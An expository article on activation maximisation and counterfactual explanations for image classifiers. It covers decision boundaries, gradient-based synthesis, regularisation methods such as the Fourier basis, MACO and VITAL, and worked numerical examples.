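# Activation maximisation and counterfactual explanations for image classifiers

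## Image classifiers, their units and their decision boundaries

An image classifier assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "crab" or "Irish setter". Most modern classifiers are deep neural networks, which learn from labelled examples by adjusting millions of numerical weights. Anyone with a copy of the network can inspect these weights, but cannot tell from them alone which features of an image lead to which class. Activation maximisation and counterfactual explanations are two ways to find out by generating images. Activation maximisation, also called feature visualisation, synthesises an image that makes a chosen part of the network respond as strongly as possible. A counterfactual explanation starts from an existing image and changes it as little as possible until the classifier assigns it to a different class. Researchers use both to study a classifier's decision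 rule, the function that assigns a class to every possible image.

### From pixels to a class

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the strength of red, green and blue. Lu (2026), in the textbook *Generative Models*, writes an image as an array x of H × W × 3 numbers, where H is the height and W the width. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 numbers and can be treated as one point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. The distance between two images is then the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values.

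The network transforms this array layer by layer. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, write this as a chain in which the first layer computes z⁽¹⁾ = f⁽¹⁾(x), the second computes z⁽²⁾ = f⁽²⁾(z⁽¹⁾), and so on to the output. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant and applies a simple non-linear function. The best-known is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero. In a convolutional network, a small grid of weights slides across the image and produces one response per position. The map of these responses is called a channel. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches and repeatedly mixes information between them.

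A unit is any part of the network whose response is a single number. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) count any scalar function of the input as a unit. This includes a single neuron, the average of a channel and a direction in a layer (a weighted sum of its neurons). It also includes a sparse-autoencoder feature, which is a direction found by a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few active parts.

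The last layer has one unit per class, and the response of each is a logit, the raw score for that class. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The classifier's answer is the class with the largest logit, which is also the class with the largest probability. But a class's probability can rise without any change in its own logit, because it also depends on the other logits. For example, if three classes have logits 4, 1 and 0, the first has a probability of about 0.94. Lowering the other two logits by 3 each raises that probability above 0.99. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, maximised logits when they synthesised images of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also tried maximising probabilities, but the resulting images were less clear.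 Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, chose logits for the same reason.

A label's decision region is the set of all inputs that receive that label. Together, the regions fill the entire input space, including arrays that show nothing recognisable. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, studied the shape of these regions in six ImageNet classifiers. They joined four images with the same predicted class into a loop along paths that kept the label, then tried to fill the loop with a surface that also kept it, moving any points that left the region back inside. All 6,000 attempts succeeded at the resolution they tested. This is consistent with the regions having no holes that would prevent a loop from being filled, though many of the arrays on these surfaces need not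 resemble photographs.

The decision boundary between regions is the set of images at which the classifier switches from one class to another. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) define the boundary between classes i and j as the set of inputs where the two logits are equal, fᵢ(x) = fⱼ(x). The classifier's answer changes there only if no third class has a higher logit.

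### The pixel gradient and the two questions

Both methods rely on the gradient of a response with respect to the pixels. For each number in the image, the gradient gives the rate at which the response would change if that number rose slightly and the rest stayed fixed. Backpropagation computes all these rates in one backward pass through the layers. Training uses the same algorithm to adjust the weights, but these methods keep the weights fixed and adjust the pixel values instead. Simonyan and colleagues explain that the gradient is the weight vector of a linear approximation to the score near a given image.

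Activation maximisation asks which input makes a unit respond most strongly. If a(x) is the unit's response, the answer is

x* = argmax a(x), over all permitted inputs x.

The basic search method is gradient ascent. It starts from an image x, often noise, and repeatedly replaces x with x + η∇a(x), where ∇a(x) is the gradient of a at x and η is a small step size.

A counterfactual explanation asks which nearest input gets a different class. For a starting image x and a target class t, the answer is

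x′ = argmin ‖x′ − x‖, over all inputs x′ that the classifier assigns to t.

The double bars stand for distance. The 2017 paper *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* applied this idea to automated decisions in general, describing the ideal explanation as the closest possible world in which the outcome differs. It also warns that the result must be a possible world as well as a close one. This matters a great deal for images, because the nearest point with a different label may lie outside the space of real images.

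A heatmap, or saliency map, scores the pixels of an existing image by their influence on the output. It can show where the evidence lies but, as Hesse and colleagues point out, only among features the image already contains. Activation maximisation and counterfactual explanations produce new images. Activation maximisation can show what a unit responds to, while a counterfactual can show, in *FiRe*'s (2026) comparison, what would have to change for the classifier to give a different answer.

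### Both answers for a linear score

With a linear score of two inputs, both questions have exact answers that one can work out by hand. Let

f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5,

and let the classifier answer "A" where f is positive and "B" where it is negative. The boundary is the line f(x) = 0. The weight vector is w = (3, 4), with length √(9 + 16) = 5, and it is also the gradient of f at every point.

Without a limit on the inputs, the score has no maximum, since doubling an input with a positive score raises the score. Suppose the input's length is at most 5. The weighted sum 3x₁ + 4x₂ equals the length of w times the length of x times the cosine of the angle between them, so it is largest when x points the same way as w and has length 5. The maximiser is therefore (3, 4), with score 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. Simonyan and colleagues used a penalty on the squared length, λ‖x‖², instead of a hard limit. For a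 linear score, this gives the maximiser w/(2λ), which points in the same direction and is also (3, 4) when λ is one half.

Now take the input (3, 2). Its score is 9 + 8 − 5 = 12, so the classifier answers "A". The score falls fastest in the direction opposite to w, by 5 for each unit of distance, so the boundary is 12/5 = 2.4 away. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give the general formula for the shortest change that reaches a linear boundary:

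r = −f(x)w / ‖w‖²

Here r = −(12/25)(3, 4) = (−1.44, −1.92), which leads to the point (1.56, 0.08). The score there is exactly zero, since 3 × 1.56 + 4 × 0.08 = 5. A definite "B" needs a slightly larger change, so *DeepFool* lengthens it by two per cent.

Both answers lie along the weight vector w. The maximiser is w itself, and the counterfactual change is −0.48 times w. The counterfactual also locates the boundary, which is the line through (1.56, 0.08) at right angles to w. For a linear classifier, that boundary is the entire decision rule. The maximiser does not depend on the constant. If the constant were −50 instead of −5, the maximiser would still be (3, 4), even though no input within the length limit would belong to class A.

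The agreement also depends on the choice of limits. If each input can range only from 0 to 1, as pixel values commonly do, the maximiser of f is (1, 1), with score 2. Any other pair of positive weights, such as 1 and 1,000, would give the same maximiser, while a negative weight would change its coordinate to 0. The maximiser then depends only on the signs of the weights. The theorem on what a maximum reveals addresses this wider problem for other functions.

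The measure of distance has a similar effect on the counterfactual. If distance is the largest change to any one coordinate, the smallest change that moves (3, 2) to the boundary lowers both coordinates by 12/7, or about 1.71, to reach roughly (1.29, 0.29). The corresponding formula in *DeepFool* shows that the direction of this change depends only on the signs of the weights, so someone who saw only the altered input could not tell that the second weight is larger than the first.

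### Why deep networks break the agreement

The two methods agree less once each class has its own logit. Activation maximisation usually raises one logit, whereas a counterfactual has to close the gap between two. If the logits are linear with weight vectors w_c and w_k, activation maximisation follows w_c and the counterfactual follows w_c − w_k. If fur raises the logits of two dog breeds equally, it can appear in the synthesised image for either breed, but it cancels out of the shortest change from one breed to the other.

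In a linear model the gradient is the weight vector everywhere, but Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, describe a deep network as having effective weights W(x) that depend on the input. In a ReLU network, for example, the ReLUs divide the input space into flat-sided regions according to which neurons are active (*Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, 2026). The network is exactly linear apart from a constant within each region, so its gradient is constant there but may change across a border.

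A small change to the worked example is enough to separate the two answers. Put each input through a ReLU first:

g(x) = 3 max(0, x₁) + 4 max(0, x₂) − 5

This network has two hidden neurons. Among inputs of length at most 5, its maximiser is still (3, 4), with a score of 20. At the starting point (−1, 3), the score is 7 and the first neuron outputs zero, so the gradient is (0, 4) and the nearest boundary point is (−1, 1.25), at distance 1.75. The counterfactual changes only the second coordinate, while the maximiser relies heavily on both. Both results are correct, but they differ because the maximiser describes the function at its peak rather than near a particular input, as the counterfactual does.

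The boundary of g is also no longer straight. It runs level to the left of (0, 1.25) and slopes down to the right of it, turning through about 37 degrees at the corner. *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (2019) characterises the curvature of such boundaries by angles like this one, between flat pieces in adjacent regions. In a large network, the boundary has so many pieces that it can behave like a curved surface. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) describes how a boundary that is flat in the last layer becomes curved when traced back to the pixels. Where the boundary is smooth, the gradient of the logit gap is at right angles to it. The shortest change therefore lines up with the gradient at the point where it reaches the boundary. That gradient may differ from the one at the starting image, so a single step along the starting gradient can miss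 that point.

A rough distance to the decision boundary is still easy to compute. Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, divide the gap between the top two logits by the length of that gap's gradient. This gives the exact answer, 12/5, in the linear example. In a deep network it is an approximation that holds only as far as the gradient stays roughly constant.

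*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) reported that, near natural images, the decision boundaries of real classifiers are flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few, and that different images share the curved directions. Measurements by Paiton and colleagues fit this finding fairly well. For each of 100 test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they searched for the direction in which the boundary was closest, then for the closest one at right angles to it, and so on. In a network with ordinary training, the changes needed to cross the boundary became visible only beyond the fiftieth direction. Many of these crossings are adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people see no meaningful change, even though the classifier's answer changes.

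They then measured curvature for 50 of the images. At every boundary point they examined, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others, and it curved more strongly in the directions their search had found than in random ones. Training for robustness, which optimises a classifier to give the same output under small worst-case changes to the image, moved the boundary further away and flattened it. The training method mattered much more than the architecture or the accuracy. These networks classify small images, so the specific numbers may not hold for larger classifiers.

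Two classifiers with nearly the same test accuracy can have very different decision boundaries around the same data. Gemou and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to the internal representations of several image networks, then searched for changes to those representations that would change the label, within a fixed distance and number of steps. On images of handwritten digits, two of the classifiers differed by about one percentage point in accuracy but by 65 points in how often the search succeeded. Because the search changed the representations rather than the pixels, the result does not show that realistic images would differ by as much.

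### Generative models and guidance

Neither formula favours images that look like photographs. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute the noisy results of plain gradient ascent to the gradient, which often has large components in fine, high-frequency patterns. Many methods therefore add a natural-image prior, a constraint or model that keeps the result similar to real photographs. A generative model, which learns from photographs to produce new images, can serve as this prior.

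In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator network maps a latent code, a list of numbers usually drawn at random, to an image. A second network learns to tell generated images from real ones, and training adjusts the generator to make its images harder to distinguish from real ones. A search for an image can then vary the code instead of the pixels.

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains that a diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually turns training images into noise. To generate an image, the model starts from noise and removes it step by step, settling coarse structure before fine detail. Guidance steers these steps with gradients from another network. In the classifier guidance of *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021), each step also follows the gradient of the log-probability of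 a chosen class, multiplied by a scale. A larger scale steers images more strongly towards the class but usually makes them less varied.

A classifier that guides a diffusion model must work on partly denoised images. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) notes that this generally rules out using an existing classifier, and it replaces the classifier's gradient with the difference between two predictions of the diffusion model, one made with the class label and one without. This is convenient for generating images, but it provides no information about a classifier someone wants to explain. An ordinary classifier's gradients can still be used, though *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that they are often weak or misaligned while the image is still very noisy.

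## Synthesising an image that excites a chosen unit

One chooses a unit, a starting image, a step size and a stopping rule, then repeats the gradient step on the pixels. Without further constraints, this usually produces noise that excites the unit strongly but shows nothing recognisable. Researchers have therefore added constraints that favour recognisable images. Each constraint also affects how the final image looks, so a reader needs to know which ones were used.

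### The procedure

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, write one step of the search as

x ← r(x + η∇a(x))

The part in brackets is the ordinary gradient-ascent step, and r is an operation that makes the image slightly more regular, for example by blurring it. Many methods also shift or rotate the image at random before each gradient calculation. In pseudocode:

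```
x ← starting image
repeat N times:
    τ ← a random small shift, scaling or rotation
    g ← gradient of a(τ(x)) with respect to x
    x ← x + η g
    x ← r(x)
return x
```

The starting image is usually random noise or a flat field. Simonyan and colleagues started from an array of zeros, which represented the average training image because their network takes images with that average subtracted. They added the average back at the end. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues drew each pixel at random between 0 and 1. They tried nine random starts per unit in small networks trained on handwritten digits and patches of photographs, and most starts led to roughly the same pattern. Larger networks are less consistent. Yosinski and colleagues found that repeated runs varied more in higher layers, with a large jump at the first layer that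 combines all positions in the image. Running the search from several starts is therefore worthwhile.

The step size has to suit the scale of the pixel values. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, give a rule that sets the first step size to about 11 for pixels with a typical magnitude of 80. Like many later researchers, they use an adaptive optimiser, which divides the step for each pixel value by the recent size of its gradient.

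Erhan and colleagues ended the search when the response had almost stopped rising. Later recipes usually fix the number of steps. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) found that the search kept improving even as they increased the number of steps exponentially. A published image may therefore produce a response somewhat below the maximum.

### Choosing the target

The narrowest target is one neuron at one position. In a convolutional network, it depends on a limited patch of the image. Mahendran and Vedaldi report that in AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, this patch is 11 pixels across for the first convolutional layer and 163 for the fifth. Pixels outside the patch have a gradient of zero, so the search doesn't change them.

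A channel's average activation covers every position, so a pattern raises it wherever it appears, and the search tends to fill the image with copies of that pattern. Olah and colleagues used channels for most of their images because they wanted to study features rather than locations.

For a whole class, the choice is between its logit and its probability. The gradient of the log-probability of class c shows the difference:

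∇log p_c = ∇z_c − Σⱼ pⱼ∇zⱼ

The sum runs over all classes and the probabilities add up to 1, so the same gradient equals the sum of pⱼ(∇z_c − ∇zⱼ) over the other classes. Each of these classes therefore adds a term that acts to lower its own logit, in proportion to its current probability. When the target is the logit, the gradient is just ∇z_c. Other logits may still change during optimisation, but lowering them does not improve the objective.

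Suppose the target is a breed of dog with probability 0.1 and a similar breed has probability 0.9. The gradient of the target's log-probability is then 0.9(∇z_c − ∇z_rival). Features that raise both logits equally cancel out, as in a counterfactual, and the search can raise the target's probability by removing features of the rival breed. An image optimised for the target's logit alone may raise the rival's logit even more, so the classifier can assign it to the rival breed.

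Olah and colleagues also got better images from logits, but they were unsure whether suppression was the reason. Their alternative explanation was that the softmax is harder to optimise through. The gradient of p_c is p_c times the expression above, so it almost vanishes when the class starts out very improbable. Maximising the log-probability removes that factor but worked no better in their experience, which counts somewhat against the alternative explanation.

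### Why plain ascent produces noise

The noise is not fully understood, but it probably has several causes. Olah and colleagues point to layers that shrink the image by moving a filter several pixels at a time or by pooling neighbouring responses. During backpropagation, these layers create checkerboard patterns in the gradient, which the search then adds to the image.

Yosinski and colleagues tentatively suggest another cause. In the first layer of the networks they measured, the five edge filters tuned to the coarsest patterns had an average activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five tuned to the finest. To use both kinds of information, the next layer may need larger weights on the fine filters. Backpropagation would then multiply the gradient by those larger weights, so the pixels would receive too much fine detail.

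The number of pixels also matters, because small changes to each one add up. If a score is linear in the pixel values, changing each value by ε in the direction that raises the score increases it by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With 150,528 values, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and ε = 0.01, the score rises by about 15, although no single change is easy to see. Many adversarial examples work this way, and images synthesised using robust classifiers contain less of this noise.

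### Constraints on the pixels

The simplest constraint is the penalty on pixel size, λ‖x‖², that Simonyan and colleagues used. A gradient step of size η on the penalty multiplies every pixel value by 1 − 2ηλ, so Yosinski and colleagues implement it by reducing the pixel values slightly at each step. This stops a few extreme pixels from dominating. Mahendran and Vedaldi note that some limit is essential in networks without normalisation layers, where scaling up the pixel values scales up the activations by the same factor. A hard limit alone was not enough, because many pixels ended up at the limit. The penalty does not discourage fine patterns, since a checkerboard and a smooth image with the same norm receive the same penalty. If the penalty is too strong, the search fails.

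Total variation penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. *Hypersolid* (2026), which reconstructs images from a network's internal representations by a similar search, uses the formula

TV(x) = Σ |xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢ,ⱼ| + |xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢ,ⱼ|

A row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 5, while 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1. The ramp 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 also has a total variation of 1, so a total variation penalty does not distinguish a sharp edge from a gradual change. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that this penalty left isolated spikes in their reconstructions. Squaring the differences between neighbouring pixels removes the spikes, but the penalty is then 1 for the edge and only 0.2 for the ramp, so the images become blurrier.

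Blurring the image every few steps has a similar effect. Olah and colleagues explain that this penalises every frequency in the image, with finer detail penalised more. Blurring therefore weakens real edges as well as noise. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image while preserving its edges, reduces this problem. Another option is to blur the gradient instead of the image, which still lets fine detail build up if it appears consistently in the gradient.

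Even a smooth image can have faint patterns everywhere, because almost every pixel has some influence on the unit. Yosinski and colleagues therefore clip pixels to zero if their values, or their estimated contributions to the response, are among the smallest. This leaves the main object on an empty background, but too much clipping makes the image harder to interpret.

Random shifts, rotations and changes of scale work differently. The search now maximises the average response over many transformed copies,

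E[a(τ(x))],

and each step estimates this average from a new random τ. A noise pattern that depends on exact alignment with the pixel grid loses its effect when the image moves, while an eye or a wheel still excites the unit. In Mahendran and Vedaldi's test on AlexNet's "tree frog" class, random shifts produced larger and crisper structures. The cost is a lower response. In one experiment by Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, removing the transformations raised the average logit from 3.2 to 12.4 but made the images less similar to photographs.

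### The Fourier basis and MACO

The Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a frequency, which is high for fine detail and low for broad shapes. It also has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets the position of its crests. Olah and colleagues adjust the coefficients z of these waves instead of the pixels:

x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z)

F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, and w multiplies each coefficient by a fixed weight. The weights are larger for low frequencies, by analogy with photographs, in which low frequencies carry most of the energy. The method also transforms the colour channels to remove the correlations between them.

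The weights change the path of the search because a plain gradient step in z changes each wave in the image by w² times its ordinary gradient. If w is 1 divided by the frequency, a wave with 50 cycles across the image changes 2,500 times more slowly than a wave with one cycle and the same gradient. Without the weights, the transform only rotates the coordinates, and plain gradient ascent takes the same steps as it would on the pixels, up to a constant factor. Zhu and Cangelosi's pseudocode has no such weights, so any reduction in noise would have to come from its random transformations.

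Changing coordinates does not rule out any image, so fine detail can still appear if the gradient keeps increasing it. Fel and colleagues found that this happens in deep modern networks. They used a vision transformer to make ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and these had far more energy at high frequencies than real photographs. They did not see this with older networks such as VGG, and adding more transformations did not remove it.

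Their method, MACO (magnitude constrained optimisation), removes this freedom. It writes each coefficient as z = re^(iφ), where r is the magnitude and φ is the phase. It fixes r at the average magnitude across a set of photographs and searches only over the phases:

φ* = argmax E[a(τ(F⁻¹(re^(iφ))))]

This halves the number of values to optimise and needs no penalty weight. Fel and colleagues chose to optimise phase because experiments show that people recognise objects mainly by phase. They run 256 steps, each with added noise and a random crop that covers a quarter of the image on average.

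Six other classifiers were then tested on images made from one residual network. They assigned 82 to 97 per cent of the MACO images to the intended class, compared with 20 to 64 per cent of those made with the older Fourier method. The MACO images thus contain features that other classifiers also associate with the class, though this does not prove that the original network relies on those features.

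MACO's fixed magnitudes also fix the total contrast, so any contrast that the unit does not need still appears somewhere in the image. To hide irrelevant areas, Fel and colleagues average the pixel gradients over the whole run and make areas with small gradients transparent. They acknowledge that a unit may respond to patterns with an unnatural spectrum, including spurious features, and that MACO cannot show these patterns faithfully. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) reports that MACO images from a large residual network and a vision transformer still contain repeated patterns.

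### One unit from start to finish

To synthesise an image that excites unit 143 in a middle layer of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, the standard recipe of Olah and colleagues starts from random Fourier coefficients. Each step turns them into an image and adds a border of 16 pixels. It then shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5 per cent, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and removes the border. The network computes the unit's response, and backpropagation computes the gradient of that response with respect to the coefficients. The Adam optimiser then updates the coefficients with a learning rate of 0.05. The cycle runs 2,560 times. The resulting image has two eyes and downward-curving edges, and looks like the top of a dog's head.

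Failed runs tend to look alike. Yosinski and colleagues describe extreme pixel values, structured high-frequency patterns and copies of a motif with no overall structure. Each symptom suggests a different cause:

- Saturated colours suggest that the limit on pixel size is too weak or the steps are too large.
- Fine grain or a checkerboard suggests that the search needs stronger transformations or better control of high frequencies.
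- A nearly uniform grey image suggests that the size penalty is too strong.
- Repeated motifs are harder to interpret. They may be an artefact, but they are also what one would expect if the target averages over positions.

Even successful runs can produce considerably different images of the same unit, depending on the settings. For the "gorilla" class, Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations of their constraints and kept four. The one they judged best combined very weak shrinkage with a blur every four steps. Another, with strong shrinkage and no blur, produced mostly fine detail, and a third showed only a few important regions. They chose the four by looking at the results, which is part of why these images are readable.

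### Units that respond to several things

A single synthesised image shows only one way to excite a unit. To find others, Olah and colleagues optimise several images at once and add a term that rewards differences between them. For each image, they compute a Gram matrix G, which records how strongly each pair of channels in a layer is active at the same positions:

Gᵢⱼ = Σ aᵢ(p)aⱼ(p), summed over all positions p

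The diversity term is the negative sum of the cosine similarities between the matrices of all pairs of images. The matrix does not record where a pattern occurs, so moving a texture to another part of the image does not count as a difference.

The new images changed the interpretation of unit 143. Some had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards, so the unit seemed to respond to fur texture rather than to heads. Photographs that strongly excited the unit also supported this reading, and one showed a spoon with a similar colour and texture. The images for another unit showed cats, foxes and cars, which have no obvious feature in common.

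The diversity term can also mislead, because forcing the images to differ may introduce unrelated details, such as extra eyes. Checking each variant against real photographs helps, although the photographs may not show everything the unit responds to. Yosinski and colleagues describe a channel that responded most strongly to dog faces but also to flowers. The flowers were partly visible in the synthesised images but absent from the nine training images that excited the channel most.

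### History of the method

Erhan and colleagues introduced activation maximisation for deep networks in 2009. They rescaled the image to a fixed norm after every step. For a unit in the first layer, this gives an image proportional to the unit's weights, as in a linear model. They studied networks trained largely without labels, on images no larger than 28 by 28 pixels. Simonyan and colleagues published their images of ImageNet classes in 2013.

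In 2015, Yosinski and colleagues combined several constraints and released software for exploring a network's units. Google published DeepDream the same year, which made the idea widely known. DeepDream usually starts from a photograph and maximises the sum of the squared activations in a layer, Σaₖ(x)². The gradient of this sum is 2Σaₖ∇aₖ, so units that are already active have the most influence. If part of a cloud slightly excites a unit for dog faces, each step makes it more like a dog face, which excites the unit further. Mahendran and Vedaldi used a related method, caricaturisation, in which the weights stay fixed at the activations of the original photograph. DeepDream images depend on the starting photograph as well as the network, so they provide less information about any single unit.

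Olah and colleagues combined the Fourier basis, random transformations and diversity terms in 2017. Their method became the standard baseline for later methods, including MACO in 2023.

### Newer architectures

The procedure needs only a gradient, so it also works on vision transformers. The main new question is what to count as a unit. Each transformer layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part exchanges information between patches using vectors called queries, keys and values, while the feed-forward part processes each patch separately. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) obtained readable images for features of the feed-forward part, but not for queries, keys or values. In 2025, Zhu and Cangelosi instead took one coordinate of a layer's output and combined its values across all patches, much like averaging a channel.

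Zhu and Cangelosi ran 1,000 optimisation steps on three convolutional networks and one vision transformer. For the "ladybug" class, all four produced red and black spots. The smallest convolutional network's image contained many separate ladybirds, while the transformer's was diffuse and had no clear outlines. They attribute this to the transformer's use of information from the whole image. The search method may also be responsible, since Fel and colleagues found that the older Fourier method works poorly on transformers.

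Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, constrain the search by resolution. An older approach, which *Hypersolid* still uses, starts with a small image and enlarges it in stages, in that case from 28 to 224 pixels across. Fort and Whitaker instead optimise all resolutions together:

x = ½ + ½ tanh(Σᵣ resize(Pᵣ))

Each Pᵣ is an image of r by r pixels, with r ranging from 1 to 224, and the tanh function keeps the result between 0 and 1. Many of these components can contribute to a broad shape at once, but only the largest can add the finest detail.

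Their targets came from CLIP, a family of models that represent images and texts as vectors in a shared space. The unit was the cosine similarity between the vectors for the image and a description such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland". They used 100 steps, with added noise and shifts of up to 56 pixels, and averaged the gradients of three models. Optimising the pixels directly gave noise. Using random transformations and several models added some structure, and adding the multi-resolution form produced a coherent scene. But some of the realism came from the target, because they also rewarded similarity to phrases such as "volumetric lighting" and penalised similarity to "Optical Character Recognition" to keep text out of the image. A few CLIP models gave poor results for no obvious reason. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) has since used the same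 technique, with components from 8 by 8 pixels upwards.

The target unit can also be in a second network attached to the first. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) synthesises images that excite sparse-autoencoder features by backpropagating through both the autoencoder and a convolutional network. It optimises the image in the Fourier basis and adds a small penalty on pixel values to keep the background dark.

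In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) applied gradient ascent to a 40-layer vision transformer followed by a model that predicts brain activity. The images they synthesised for a brain region that responds to faces raised its predicted activity to about four times the level for a photograph of a face. They interpret these images as exaggerated, adversarial stimuli rather than typical examples of what the region prefers. *LINE* (2026) reports that gradient-based searches often reach high activations through uninterpretable noise.

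## Using real images and generative models to guide the synthesis

Smoothness penalties and fixed spectra capture only simple properties of photographs, so an image can satisfy both without showing anything recognisable. A set of reference images or a generative model gives the search much more information about real photographs, such as which shapes, textures and objects occur together. The results are usually easier to recognise, but some of their content may come from the photographs rather than from the unit.

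Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues took this approach in 2016, in *Synthesizing the Preferred Inputs for Neurons in Neural Networks via Deep Generator Networks*. The search adjusts the latent code c of a generator network G:

c* = argmax a(G(c))

By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the code is Jᵀ∇a, where ∇a is the pixel gradient and the matrix J records how each pixel changes with each number in the code. If part of the pixel gradient points towards a checkerboard that no small change to the code can produce, multiplying by Jᵀ removes that part. This suppresses much of the noise, but it also prevents the search from reaching images outside the generator's range, even if the unit would respond to them more strongly.

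### Matching real images inside the network

Görgün and colleagues use real images without a generator. Their method, VITAL, searches for an image that produces similar activations to a set of reference images in several layers of the network, rather than maximising the unit's response directly. For a class, the references are 50 random training images of that class. For an inner unit, they are the 50 patches of training images that activate it most, with no more than one patch from each image.

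A channel has one activation at each position in the image. VITAL sorts these activations from lowest to highest, does the same for every reference image, and averages the references' sorted lists rank by rank. The loss for the channel is

L = (1/P) Σₖ (z₍ₖ₎ − r₍ₖ₎)²

where P is the number of positions, z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th value in the synthesised image's sorted list and r₍ₖ₎ is the k-th value in the averaged list. The full loss combines all the channels in the chosen layers and adds small penalties on total variation and pixel size.

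Suppose a channel has activations of 9, 0, 8 and 7 at four positions in the synthesised image. Two reference images have the sorted lists 0, 1, 2, 9 and 0, 1, 4, 7, which average to 0, 1, 3, 8. The synthesised image's sorted list is 0, 7, 8, 9, so the loss is (0 + 36 + 25 + 1)/4 = 15.5. Gradient steps mainly lower the 7 and the 8, while the 9 hardly changes. An image with three copies of a motif therefore moves towards having one, as in the references. Maximising the channel's average would reward all three copies.

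Sorting discards the positions, so the loss does not specify how the parts of an object fit together. This probably explains some of the failures that Görgün and colleagues report, including an ambulance with a confused layout and a Persian cat with an unrealistic structure.

Matching activations can also reproduce features that merely occur alongside the target. For example, the reference images for a unit that responds to animals' ears may be full of grass, which strongly activates other channels. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score before sorting. The scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the unit and divides its response among the activations that contributed to it. Activations caused by grass then add nothing to the target distribution if their relevance is zero, but remain if they contribute to the unit's response.

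Görgün and colleagues use relevance scores when visualising inner units but usually omit them for whole classes. When they added the scores for "agaric", a type of mushroom, the image still showed the cap but not the stem. They describe this as a trade-off, since the stem helps people recognise a mushroom even if the classifier makes little use of it.

### How well VITAL works

Görgün and colleagues synthesised images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and checked whether each network assigned its own images to the intended class. They also tested the images with CLIP, which chose the class whose name best matched the image. The table gives the percentage of images that received the intended class.

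| Network | Own answer, VITAL | Own answer, MACO | CLIP, VITAL | CLIP, MACO | CLIP, real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 99.9 | 29.4 | 66.6 | 12.9 | 69.1 |
| ConvNeXt | 99.97 | 66.1 | 63.5 | 7.2 | 65.7 |
| DenseNet121 | 99.9 | 9.2 | 58.7 | 9.3 | 70.6 |
| ViT-L-16 | 99.8 | 44.3 | 68.2 | 3.9 | 64.8 |
| ViT-L-32 | 89.6 | 24.9 | 56.0 | 17.5 | 65.8 |

The networks' own classifications are weak evidence for VITAL. ResNet50 computes its logits from the average of each channel in its last block. An image that matches the sorted activations there also matches those averages, so its logits equal the average logits of the reference images. The method therefore almost guarantees high accuracy. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 images from other classes to the references, ResNet50's accuracy stayed at 99.9 per cent, but CLIP's fell from 67 to 47 per cent.

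CLIP provides a more independent test, and VITAL has a large advantage on it. But the MACO results need some caution, because other classifiers recognised Fel and colleagues' own MACO images far more often. The settings may explain part of the gap. When Görgün and colleagues raised the resolution of the MACO images from 224 to 1,024 pixels, ResNet50's accuracy on them fell from 29 to 2 per cent.

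They also compared the synthesised images of 90 inner units with the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. A VITAL image activated the unit more strongly than one of these photographs about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for a MACO image. Maximising a unit's response under strict constraints can therefore produce a weaker response than the best real photographs do.

In a study with 58 participants, VITAL received far more scores of 4 or 5 out of 5 than the other methods, both for matching a class name and for matching photographs that excited an inner unit. The second task favours VITAL, which uses such photographs as references. In a third task, participants described each image in their own words, and a text encoder measured how similar their descriptions were to the class name. VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than any other method's.

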